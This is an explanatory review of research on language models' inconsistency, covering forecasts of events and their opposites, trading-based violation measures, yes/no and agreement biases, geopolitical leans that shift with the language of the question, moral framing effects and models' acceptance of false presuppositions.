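Researchers can test a model's consistency by asking for the probability of a ceasefire in one conversation and the probability of no ceasefire in another, then checking whether the two forecasts add up to 1. They don't have to wait for the outcome. Both questions come with the same information, so new evidence can't explain a total other than 1.

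In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency tests for models that outperform people, because people can't easily check those models' answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues report in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that the earlier study found GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave contradictory answers to one-sentence forecasting questions and their opposites. They then built a much larger version of the test.

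### Making the question pairs

They started from three sets of yes/no questions. The first contains 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024 and passed a quality filter. For the second, language models wrote questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles mostly report things that happened, so most of these questions would have resolved "yes". To balance them, GPT-4o swapped in other names, for example asking about a Ford software upgrade instead of a Tesla one. The third contains 900 invented questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

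GPT-4o then wrote an opposite for each question, with full resolution criteria, and another model call removed pairs whose criteria were not true opposites. The forecasting models received one question at a time, with its criteria and dates but no news.

This procedure checks whether the two questions in a pair are logical opposites, but not whether they differ in tone. In an example for a related check, the opposite of a party gaining a majority is the party "failing to gain" one. Some of the measured inconsistency could therefore come from loaded verbs, the problem Rugg found with "forbid".

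The study covers forecasts in general and has no separate results for wars. GPT-4o's instructions for the news questions were to avoid sensitive topics, including politics, so that set probably contains very little geopolitics.

### The profit from an inconsistent forecast

The simplest measure of inconsistency is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1. Paleka and colleagues object that this treats answers of 0.50 and 0.60 the same as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, since both sums are off by 0.10. The second pair is a much more serious disagreement, because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at 1%.

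Their own measure of a violation is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They imagine a market maker, a dealer who quotes the forecasts as prices and adjusts them as people trade. A trader who moves a price from a to p earns ln(p/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't, so the trader makes money by moving the price towards the truth and loses money by moving it away. If two forecasts are inconsistent, the trader can move them to a consistent pair and profit whatever happens.

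For a direct forecast d and a forecast o for the opposite question, it is:

violation = −2 ln( √(d(1 − o)) + √((1 − d)o) )

The ceasefire pair had forecasts of 0.30 and 0.82, so:

violation = −2 ln( √(0.30 × 0.18) + √(0.70 × 0.82) ) = −2 ln(0.2324 + 0.7576) ≈ 0.020

The trader moves the price of a ceasefire to 0.2347 on both questions and earns 2 cents whether or not a ceasefire comes. If it comes, the trader loses 24.5 cents on the direct question, where the price started at 0.30, and gains 26.5 cents on the opposite one, where the implied price started at 0.18. If it doesn't, the trader gains 8.9 cents on the direct question and loses 6.9 cents on the opposite one.

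That price, about 0.235, is also the reconciled forecast, which is the average of the two forecasts in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, 0.30 is −0.847 and 0.18 is −1.516, and their average, −1.182, converts back to 0.235. The midpoint was 0.240, so the choice of average makes little difference here, though it matters more for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

For small swings, the violation is roughly proportional to the squared swing divided by m(1 − m), where m is the midpoint. The squared swing also measured the loss in Brier score, and dividing it by m(1 − m) makes the test stricter for rare events. Answers of 0.50 and 0.54 give a violation of 0.0016, while answers of 0.05 and 0.99, which have the same sum, give 0.016.

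Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if its violation is 0.01 or more. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 barely fail, and the ceasefire pair's violation is twice the threshold.

### Failure rates in 2024

The opposites check is one of ten in the study. The table shows how often three OpenAI models from 2024 failed each check. The figures for o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini come from the news questions, and those for GPT-4o come from the 2028 questions.

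| Check | What must hold for events P, Q and R | o1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or than Q, and no less likely than P + Q − 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% |
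| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as each, and no likelier than their sum | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| And-or | P + Q equals "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | "P or Q" equals P + "Q but not P" | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Conditional | P × (Q if P) equals "P and Q" | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Double conditional | P × (Q if P) × (R if P and Q) equals all three together | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of Q and of not Q | 45% | 27% | 35% |

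Each model failed about half of the opposite pairs. GPT-4o-mini's average violation on them was 0.036. At a midpoint of 0.50, that corresponds to a swing of about 0.095 in either direction, so the forecast would be roughly 0.60 or 0.40 depending on which question someone asked.

Ranking the checks by these percentages would be a mistake because some are easier to pass than others. Some checks only set limits, which a careless forecaster can often satisfy by a wide margin. The double conditional multiplies three forecasts and compares the result with a fourth, so it has more chances for error.

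Scores for opposites and paraphrases can be compared because both use the same formula, with 1 − o, where o is the forecast for the opposite outcome, replacing the forecast for the second wording. o1-mini failed the two checks about equally often, so naming the opposite outcome explains little of its inconsistency. The opposite question did make the other two models less consistent than a paraphrase did. GPT-4o-mini's average violation was 0.036 on opposites and 0.013 on paraphrases, and GPT-4o's figures were 0.033 and 0.014.

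Inconsistent forecasters also tended to be inaccurate. The average violation over all ten checks correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

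For the opposite check alone, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about opposites were, if anything, less accurate. At most 14 forecasters entered this analysis, so −0.36 could easily be chance. Still, the result gives little reason to use opposite questions alone instead of waiting for outcomes.

### Forcing the forecasts to agree

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system they call ArbitrageForecaster. In its simplest form, it asks a model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, then returns the reconciled forecast, which would be 0.235 for the ceasefire question.

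The system's design doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts for a question and its opposite. When someone asks the opposite question, the system writes an opposite of that question, which may be worded differently from the original. The researchers therefore also applied the method to its own output, up to four times.

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the share of opposite pairs that failed fell from 43% to 9% after four rounds. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, the failure rate on the conditional check rose from 88% to 96%, and the average violation over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046.

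Because the Brier score squares errors, the midpoint of two forecasts scores at least as well as the average of their scores, and the reconciled forecast is usually close to the midpoint. Yet the Brier score had already risen to 0.204 after one round, which suggests that the forecasts implied by the opposite questions were considerably worse than the direct ones. GPT-4o-mini may have been bad at questions containing "not", in which case averaging mixed bad answers into better ones.

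Other versions did better. Reconciling paraphrases lowered the Brier score to 0.175, and repeatedly applying the expected-evidence check lowered it to 0.173 and reduced the average violation. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy, or in the checks that a version didn't target. They tested only a few versions because of the cost. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and they estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

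### Later models

Training a model to forecast can make its forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a version that its researchers trained on about 52,000 open-ended forecasting questions and 2,000 yes/no ones. They ran both on the questions for 2028. Training reduced the average violation on paraphrases from 0.030 to 0.020 but raised it on opposites from 0.043 to 0.063. The training rewarded accuracy on each question separately and did not directly reward consistency between opposites. That could explain why this consistency didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

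Larger models also have this problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a squared error of 0.047 on opposite questions for an unaided GPT-5.1.

In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) measured this in more detail by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, pairs of opposite questions from Paleka and colleagues' collection. Kotawala averaged between 4 and 24 answers to each question. If the inconsistency were only random variation, it should shrink as more answers are averaged, but moving each pair to its midpoint kept improving the Brier score by 0.008 to 0.010. By the square rule, this improvement corresponds to a typical swing of 0.09 to 0.10, similar to the figure for GPT-4o-mini.

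These question pairs came from forecasting sites and resolved in 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data may have included some of the outcomes, so its answers are not true forecasts. Knowing the outcomes should make the model more consistent.

### Random variation

Most tests use only one or a few answers per question, so random variation can strongly affect the results. Suppose a model's answers to each of two opposite questions vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model is perfectly consistent on average, but its sums would typically differ from 1 by almost 0.06, and about 16% of its pairs would fail the 0.01 threshold.

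Averaging the swing over many questions removes most of this noise because positive and negative errors cancel, but averaging the violation does not, since a violation is never negative. A study that reports violations or failure rates therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs of one wording.

Paleka and colleagues' second measure assumes a noise level instead of measuring one. It treats each probability as an estimate from 400 simulated futures and tests whether the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. For opposites, its failure rates are close to those of the trading measure, but a real model's answers could vary by more or less than the assumed noise.

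Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured the noise on text classification, not forecasts. They used 480 pairs of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" They avoided the shorter "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can take a negative question as a leading one. The forecasting question "Will A and B not sign?" carries the same risk.

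They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it every question twice and used the differences between its answers to work out how large a gap noise alone would produce. The sum of Jev's probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. That is about five times the noise level, so noise alone does not explain this small inconsistency.

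The other model, Qwen3.8-27B, was less consistent, and the direction of its error depended on how the researchers obtained the probability. When they read it from the model's chances of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", the sums fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When they asked the same model to write down a probability, the sums exceeded 1 by 0.054. A claim that a model leans towards "yes" or "no" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how the probability was obtained.

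Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the opposite check almost perfectly. Such a result depends partly on whether the model has access to its earlier answers, as GPT-5 did in the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues.

### Several outcomes that should add up to 1

The test extends to any set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Kotawala's most extreme example is the question of which sector will produce the largest stock market flotation by an American AI startup in 2026. The four sectors received probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, a total of 2.50. In a political example, though not one about conflict, the probabilities for the possible years of the next British general election added up to 2.01.

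In both cases the four numbers came from four different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3), each of which judged one outcome without seeing the others. Kotawala was studying systems that divide a question among several models, and the totals are a good reason for caution about those systems. They don't show that any single model would give four mutually exclusive outcomes a total of 2.50.

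To gauge how much of the inconsistency depends on mixing models, Kotawala ran a control experiment that replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 22% and 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the type of check. Random sampling doesn't seem to explain all of the remainder. When Kotawala set the sampling randomness to zero, inconsistency almost quadrupled on opposite pairs but fell by more than half on sets of outcomes.

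Replacing the original four models with four stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average distance from a consistent set by 39% on Polymarket questions, but 98% of the sets were still inconsistent to some degree. That experiment also mixed models.

In another experiment, Kotawala showed each model the full list of outcomes, the rule that their probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298 on 20 sets. Much of the error seems to come from judging an outcome without the alternatives in the prompt. A user who asks separately about a ceasefire, a frozen conflict and a military victory may get the same error.

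Li and colleagues report the clearest figure for a single model. When Jev judged each of three mutually exclusive labels in a separate request, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Support theory predicts a total above 1 for three or more possibilities, but Qwen3.8-27B did not show this pattern, so it may not be general.

### What a sum of 1 leaves open

A forecaster that answers 0.50 to every question passes the opposite, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but is still useless. When a forecaster fails a check, the failure also isn't enough to tell which answer is wrong. If the true chance of a ceasefire is 0.30, the direct forecast in the example was exactly right, and reconciling it with the answer to the opposite question made it less accurate.

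*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which studies simulated opinions and not forecasts, points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the laws of probability alone don't force the answers to agree. On this view, an answer can count as something the model believes independently of the wording only if the answers are consistent. If a model gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18 for the same ceasefire, "the model's forecast" is not yet a well-defined number, and a user who sees only one of the two can't tell.

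In the same study, when the researchers replace a claim with its opposite, they also convert every probability in the prompt. If the ceasefire question quotes a market price of 0.30 for a ceasefire, the opposite question should quote 0.70 for no ceasefire. Otherwise the two prompts give the model conflicting probabilities, and it may anchor on them.

Finally, the test misses any premise that moves the midpoint but not the swing, as in the earlier example of the confident asker. A presupposition such as "Now that A's offensive has collapsed" can do this if it appears in both questions, and so can one-sided news articles included in both prompts.

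## Do models tend to say yes? Split-ballot experiments on language models

Most tests with opposite questions measured how inconsistent the forecasts were, but not which way they leaned. An acquiescent model should lean toward "yes", agreeing with both a statement and its reverse. Researchers have looked for this lean with split-ballot experiments, which in surveys give each wording to a different group of people. The same model can be given both wordings because it can't see its earlier answers in a new conversation.

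The experiments in this section all collected opinions, classifications, moral verdicts or ratings rather than forecasts, though two of the studies concerned disputes between countries.

### Early survey experiments

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reworded 176 two-option opinion questions from Pew surveys of Americans to suggest the first option. One original question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that" and mentioned only "more united". Nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 and now long out of date, answered each version 50 times.

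Six models chose the suggested option significantly more often, by 2 to 19 percentage points. One chose it 12 points less often, and two showed no significant change. This looks like weak acquiescence, but every model also changed its answers in response to typing errors, which people ignore. Scrambling letters inside words shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to these questions by up to 29 points, while the suggestive wording shifted them by 6. No model matched people on all five wording effects tested.

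People with firm opinions are less sensitive to wording. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that most of the models did not share this pattern. For the suggestive wording alone, however, seven of the nine models did change their answers more on questions where their original answers varied more, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.54. If this carries over to forecasts, wording should matter most where a model is least certain.

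### A lean towards "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply to "Wouldn't you agree?" Braun tested five models on nine classification tasks in English, German and Polish. All the tasks used legal texts, but some were mainly about language, such as recognising a definition.

Each task had five wordings. For a contract clause, the neutral wording asked whether it was "Valid" or "Void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

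In English, the models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when the neutral question was replaced by the plain yes/no question, where that option became "no". Acquiescence would have made them choose it less often. In the "disagree" version, "no" means agreement with the statement, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models tended to answer "no" whatever it meant. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

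That conclusion depends on the baseline. In the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first option, so comparing how often models said "no" with how often they chose the second option confuses the word with its meaning. The table instead compares the "agree" and "disagree" versions of the 3,394 English questions directly, like questions about an event and its opposite.

| Model | Chose first option when neutral | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Swing, in points |
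| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −1 |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes". All five did in Polish, and the results in German were mixed.

Both comparisons use the same answers. Every model endorsed the first option less often in the "agree" and "disagree" versions than in the neutral one, possibly because the neutral question always named that option first, which may have made it more attractive. But "yes" came before "no" in the instructions, so a preference for whatever comes first could explain the positive swings too.

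The effect of adding "don't" is easier to interpret. In English, all five models said "yes" to "Don't you agree?" 4 to 8 points more often than to "Do you agree?" *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) also found that many models said "yes" more often when a question contained an expression seeking agreement. But more pressure doesn't always produce more agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a confident tag produced less agreement than a tentative one.

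Takayama and colleagues also found that models were particularly inconsistent when an antonym replaced a word in the question. Asking whether talks will "collapse" instead of "succeed" raises this problem. Some of the tendencies the researchers measured were present before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

### Opinions about the United States and China

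*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a statement with its reverse on each of seven topics to separate models' tendency to agree from their opinions. The topics were Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, the Belt and Road Initiative, semiconductors and alternatives to the dollar. The Taiwan statement was that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reverse swapped "preserve" and "undermine".

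Five of the 11 models came from Chinese companies, five from American ones and one, Mistral Small, from Europe. Each model answered both versions of the seven statements 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 answers. These are opinions about geopolitics, not forecasts. The Taiwan statement comes close to a prediction, but it has no deadline or resolution criteria.

The researchers score "strongly agree" as +2, "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2, with refusals and neutral answers as 0. They then reverse signs where necessary so that positive scores always favour the United States and negative scores always favour China. Agreeing that the commitment would preserve stability therefore scores +1, and agreeing that it would undermine stability scores −1.

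A model that agrees with both a statement and its reverse scores +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The average of its scores, called the net lean, is 0, and half the difference between them is 1. A model that disagrees with the statement and agrees with the reverse scores −1 both times, so its net lean is −1 and its half-difference is 0. These two measures correspond to the midpoint and swing of a pair of forecasts.

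Mistral and Qwen, a model from Alibaba, both had a swing of 0.22. Qwen's net lean was −0.73, which is statistically significant (p = 0.003), while Mistral's was +0.05 (p = 0.87). Models can have the same swing and different leans because the swing measures how far a model's two scores are from their average, wherever that average lies on the scale. After a correction for testing 11 models, only Qwen and three other Chinese models had a significant lean.

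Although their reported swings were equal, Mistral mostly agreed with what it read, and Qwen more often disagreed. Before any signs were reversed, Mistral's average answer was +1.22 and Qwen's was −0.54. The swings look the same partly because Guey and colleagues report only their size, not their sign.

Averaging over topics also removes most of the yes-saying. The original statement favours the United States on four topics and China on three. If a model agrees equally with everything, the half-differences on the three China topics cancel those on three of the other four, leaving a seventh of the total. For Mistral, a seventh of 1.22 is 0.17, not far from the reported 0.22. Average agreement is therefore the better measure of yes-saying in this study. For a single pair of statements, it equals the swing defined for forecasts, on a scale from −2 to +2.

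The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns are averages of the study's scores for each topic.

| Model | Average agreement | Reported swing | Net lean | Lean in English | Lean in Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small | +1.22 | 0.22 | +0.05 | +0.29 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.89 | 0.08 | +0.52 | +0.77 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.28 | 0.24 | −1.19 | −0.90 | −1.49 |
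| Seed 2.0 Lite | +0.13 | 0.01 | −0.72 | −0.06 | −1.38 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 | +0.51 | −0.65 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.74 | −0.09 | −1.39 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | −0.54 | 0.22 | −0.73 | −0.16 | −1.30 |

Across all the answers, whether a model saw the original statement or its reverse explained only 0.13% of the variation in scores. This figure understates the effect of wording because the sign reversals cancel a uniform tendency to agree, as Guey and colleagues point out, and models with opposite tendencies offset each other. The average agreement of all 11 models is just +0.02, although individual models range from −0.69 to +1.22. Gemini's tendency to disagree lowers the average, but it doesn't reduce the bias for someone who uses only Mistral.

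### The language of the question

All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was 0.84 on the scale from −2 to +2, and individual shifts ranged from 0.49 for Mistral to 1.32 for Seed, ByteDance's model. A general tendency to agree more in Mandarin cannot easily explain this, because the balanced pairs cancel it out.

Guey and colleagues also asked the questions in Portuguese to see whether any language other than English would have the same effect. The average shift towards China was only 0.12, and it appeared in eight of the 11 models. They think the Mandarin text in the models' training data is a likely cause, but they did not vary the training data, so they cannot confirm this.

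Of the four Chinese models, only DeepSeek had a strong lean in English. Qwen, Seed and MiniMax were close to neutral in English, and their significant overall leans came almost entirely from Mandarin. Seed took no side in 58% of its answers, which pulls its scores towards zero. Grok, an American model, looks neutral overall only because it favoured the United States in English and China in Mandarin.

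A second study, *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), found a weaker effect of language. It tested small open models from seven developers on invented disputes between real countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft in its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two away from it, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

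The models were smaller than those Guey and colleagues tested. The disputes also had to make sense for any pair of countries, which excluded Taiwan, Xinjiang and semiconductor policy. The effect of Mandarin may therefore depend on the topic as well as the model. The translation may also have affected the results, since the language model Claude translated the scenarios without a professional translator.

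### Opposite questions without "yes" or "no"

For each dispute, Bladon and Bent asked models which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A consistent model should favour one country in the first question and the other in the second. They kept only the scenarios in which the preference reversed in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Of the 79 scenarios, 31 passed, and 75 would have passed at a threshold of 50%.

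A preference for the word "yes" cannot explain these failures, because the answers were "A" and "B". The researchers attributed them to the wording or position of the options and left the inconsistent scenarios out of their main analysis. This is sensible for measuring bias towards a country, but it discards the cases where wording mattered most. For the same reason, a forecasting study that dropped inconsistent question pairs would underestimate how much forecasts depend on framing.

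In the remaining scenarios, Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. When the chat model could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the odds fell to about 2.3 to 1. But reasoning made Gemma's and GLM's preferences stronger.

### Negation in moral questions

The largest inconsistencies occur on moral questions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone should take an action, or that the person should not. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could rob a store to pay for it. American commercial models agreed with the statement that he should rob the store 40% of the time, but disagreed with the statement that he should not rob it 98% of the time.

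The four smallest open models rejected both versions most often. They agreed that people "should" act in 24% of cases and that they "should not" in 23%, a swing of about −27 points. The other groups were much more consistent, with swings of about −4 points for American commercial models and +8 for Chinese ones.

A careful person could reject both "should" and "should not" statements about the same action, because an action can be permissible without being required. However, people who read a sample of 198 responses found only one that called an action permissible but not required. This problem doesn't arise with statements about whether an event happens, since exactly one of "the event happens" and "the event does not happen" must be true.

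They did find that forced answers exaggerated the models' support for the actions. Of 102 responses scored as support, 39 did not really express it. In 13% of the full sample, the written reasoning contradicted the answer. The models had to choose before explaining, so the answer may have been a quick reaction that the reasoning then failed to support.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that the models they tested, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, unlike people.

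### Separating the word from the verdict

If a model says "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes that action, it may favour the word "no", favour the last option, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. All three explanations predict the same two answers, so reversing the question alone cannot distinguish them.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separately varied whether questions asked about approval or opposition, the order of "yes" and "no", and whether the answers used those words or neutral labels such as "A" and "B". The experiment collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in 23 configurations. A preference for the word "no" should disappear when neutral labels replace it, while a preference for the last option should shift when the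 order is reversed. A tendency to affirm what the question proposes should remain under both changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsement than when "no" meant endorsement, though this estimate is missing some answers. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 70 of those points, and the position of the options accounted for the other 21. Huang found no clear tendency to affirm or reject when neutral labels replaced the words, so a model can appear to disagree with almost everything because of how the options are worded and ordered.

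OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse. Without reasoning, its yes/no answers were almost balanced, with a gap of 8 points. But with neutral labels, it had a 42-point preference for affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias towards the word "no" probably cancelled this preference in the ordinary yes/no test. Luna's result is the closest of these to acquiescence in people. It isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the questions didn't reveal what the asker believed.

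These results help explain why the studies disagree. Braun's questions varied the answer word and its meaning but did not separately vary the order of the options. Guey and colleagues' design cancelled out any uniform tendency to agree, but they note that the swing they measured may include a preference for whichever outcome a comparison names first. They also can't distinguish an opinion from a tendency to agree with particular claims. A model that shows no yes-saying tendency in one study may have two opposite tendencies that offset each other, which another design would reveal.

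The evidence does not support a general rule that models tend to say "yes" or "no". Mistral Small tends to agree with statements about geopolitics, small open models tend to reject moral claims, and Sonnet 4.5 favours a particular word. Correcting every model by ten points, the bias often quoted for people, would make some models' answers worse.

Reasoning reduced several of these effects, as the low-effort explanation of acquiescence would predict. It removed 70 of Sonnet 4.5's 91 points and cut Luna's tendency to affirm from 42 points to 22. But GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from 1 point to 19 with some reasoning, then fell to 11 with more. Asking for reasoning also didn't guarantee it, since Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 99% of its answers at low reasoning effort.

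### From verdicts to probabilities

A model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" is less likely to affect a forecast it writes as a number. But if researchers calculate the number from the model's chances of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", any such preference directly affects the forecast. This may be why Qwen3.8-27B's error changed direction when Li, He and Li asked it to write down the probability instead.

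Huang's graded ratings are the nearest equivalent to written probabilities. The models rated each course of action on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with several wordings and with the ends of the scale reversed. Huang subtracted the rating of the alternative from that of the action to get a score from −1 to +1. Across equivalent wordings, each configuration's scores typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21. On a probability scale, which is half as wide, that would be about 0.05 to 0.11, similar to the swings of 0.09 to 0.10 found in forecasts. The comparison is rough because it sets moral ratings beside forecasts of events.

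Verdicts change more because a small shift can carry a model across the line between "yes" and "no". Huang describes the chance that a model endorses an action with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's preference according to its ratings, m is the shift caused by the wording, and s measures how gradually the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The sign before m depends on the wording. With m and s both at 0.2, a model with no preference (θ = 0) endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a strong preference (θ = 0.8), it endorses the action 99% and 95% of the time.

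A large effect on yes-or-no answers can reflect a small change in the model's underlying probabilities. If a model's probability of a ceasefire falls from 0.52 to 0.48, its answer to "Will there be a ceasefire?" may switch from "yes" to "no".

Opinions also seem to depend more on wording when the evidence is less decisive. Guey and colleagues ran their test on questions about cultural values and on scientific questions, such as whether human activity or natural variability is the main cause of recent warming. All 11 models had a smaller swing on the scientific questions, and five had none. Grok's swing was 0.09 on science and 0.69 on values. Forecasting questions about contested conflicts are probably more like the questions about values, because the evidence rarely settles them.

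The effect of Mandarin may also carry over to forecasts, but these experiments cannot show how much. A model that treats American support for Taiwan as destabilising might give a higher probability of a crisis after a new American commitment. To measure this, researchers would have to ask for the same forecast in both languages, with the same resolution criteria and evidence.

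## Questions that take a claim for granted

Asking a question and its opposite shows whether a model leans towards whichever outcome is named, but it cannot remove a claim that both take for granted. "Will the coming offensive succeed?" and "Will the coming offensive fail?" both presuppose that there will be an offensive. If none takes place, the answer to each is no.

A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. It remains when a speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or adds a word such as "possibly". Linguists call this projection. "A has stopped shelling the port", "A has not stopped shelling the port" and "Has A stopped shelling the port?" all imply that A was shelling it. By contrast, "A did not shell the port" denies the shelling, because the shelling is what the sentence "A shelled the port" asserts.

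Many everyday expressions carry presuppositions, including "the", "again", "stop", "after the invasion" and verbs such as "know" and "regret". *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites experiments in which people processed presupposed content faster and less deeply than claims made outright. Listeners often just accept such content, which linguists call accommodation. If someone mentions taking their dog to the vet, listeners rarely question whether the dog exists, though they might question a more unusual pet.

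### False claims at five strengths

The experiments on models mostly use claims already true or false, not forecasts. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and used five queries for each. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral query asks the model to verify the claim. The mild query mentions that the asker has come across the claim and requests more information. The firm query calls the claim widely accepted and requests further evidence. The fourth query asks for an article confirming the claim, and the fifth demands a report confirming it.

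The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model correctly disputed. The first figure in each cell is without reasoning (with minimal reasoning for GPT-5 Mini), and the second is with reasoning.

| Model | Neutral | Mild | Firm | Writing request | Writing demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 / 78.8 | 59.4 / 68.7 | 47.9 / 63.4 | 30.0 / 50.2 | 15.5 / 29.6 |
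| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 / 80.0 | 59.3 / 71.4 | 61.7 / 69.5 | 41.4 / 59.8 | 36.5 / 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 / 78.9 | 64.4 / 70.5 | 65.1 / 67.9 | 49.1 / 61.3 | 46.5 / 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 / 79.2 | 68.3 / 71.1 | 63.2 / 66.7 | 51.3 / 61.4 | 54.3 / 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 / 84.7 | 72.6 / 77.9 | 74.7 / 74.5 | 73.6 / 68.1 | 57.2 / 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 / 84.0 | 77.7 / 79.2 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 62.2 / 70.3 | 45.3 / 58.8 |

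GPT-OSS 20B had the largest fall, from disputing 72.7% of false claims to disputing 15.5%, without reasoning. Part of that fall comes from a change of task, because a demand for a report confirming a claim tells the model what to write as well as assuming the claim is true. The firm version is closer to a loaded forecasting question, and under it the model still disputed 47.9% of false claims. Even that version isn't a presupposition in the linguist's strict sense, since it states outright that people accept the claim.

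On true claims, the same model's accuracy rose from 46.8% for the neutral query to 75.7% for the writing demand. Stronger wording therefore made it agree more often with both true and false claims.

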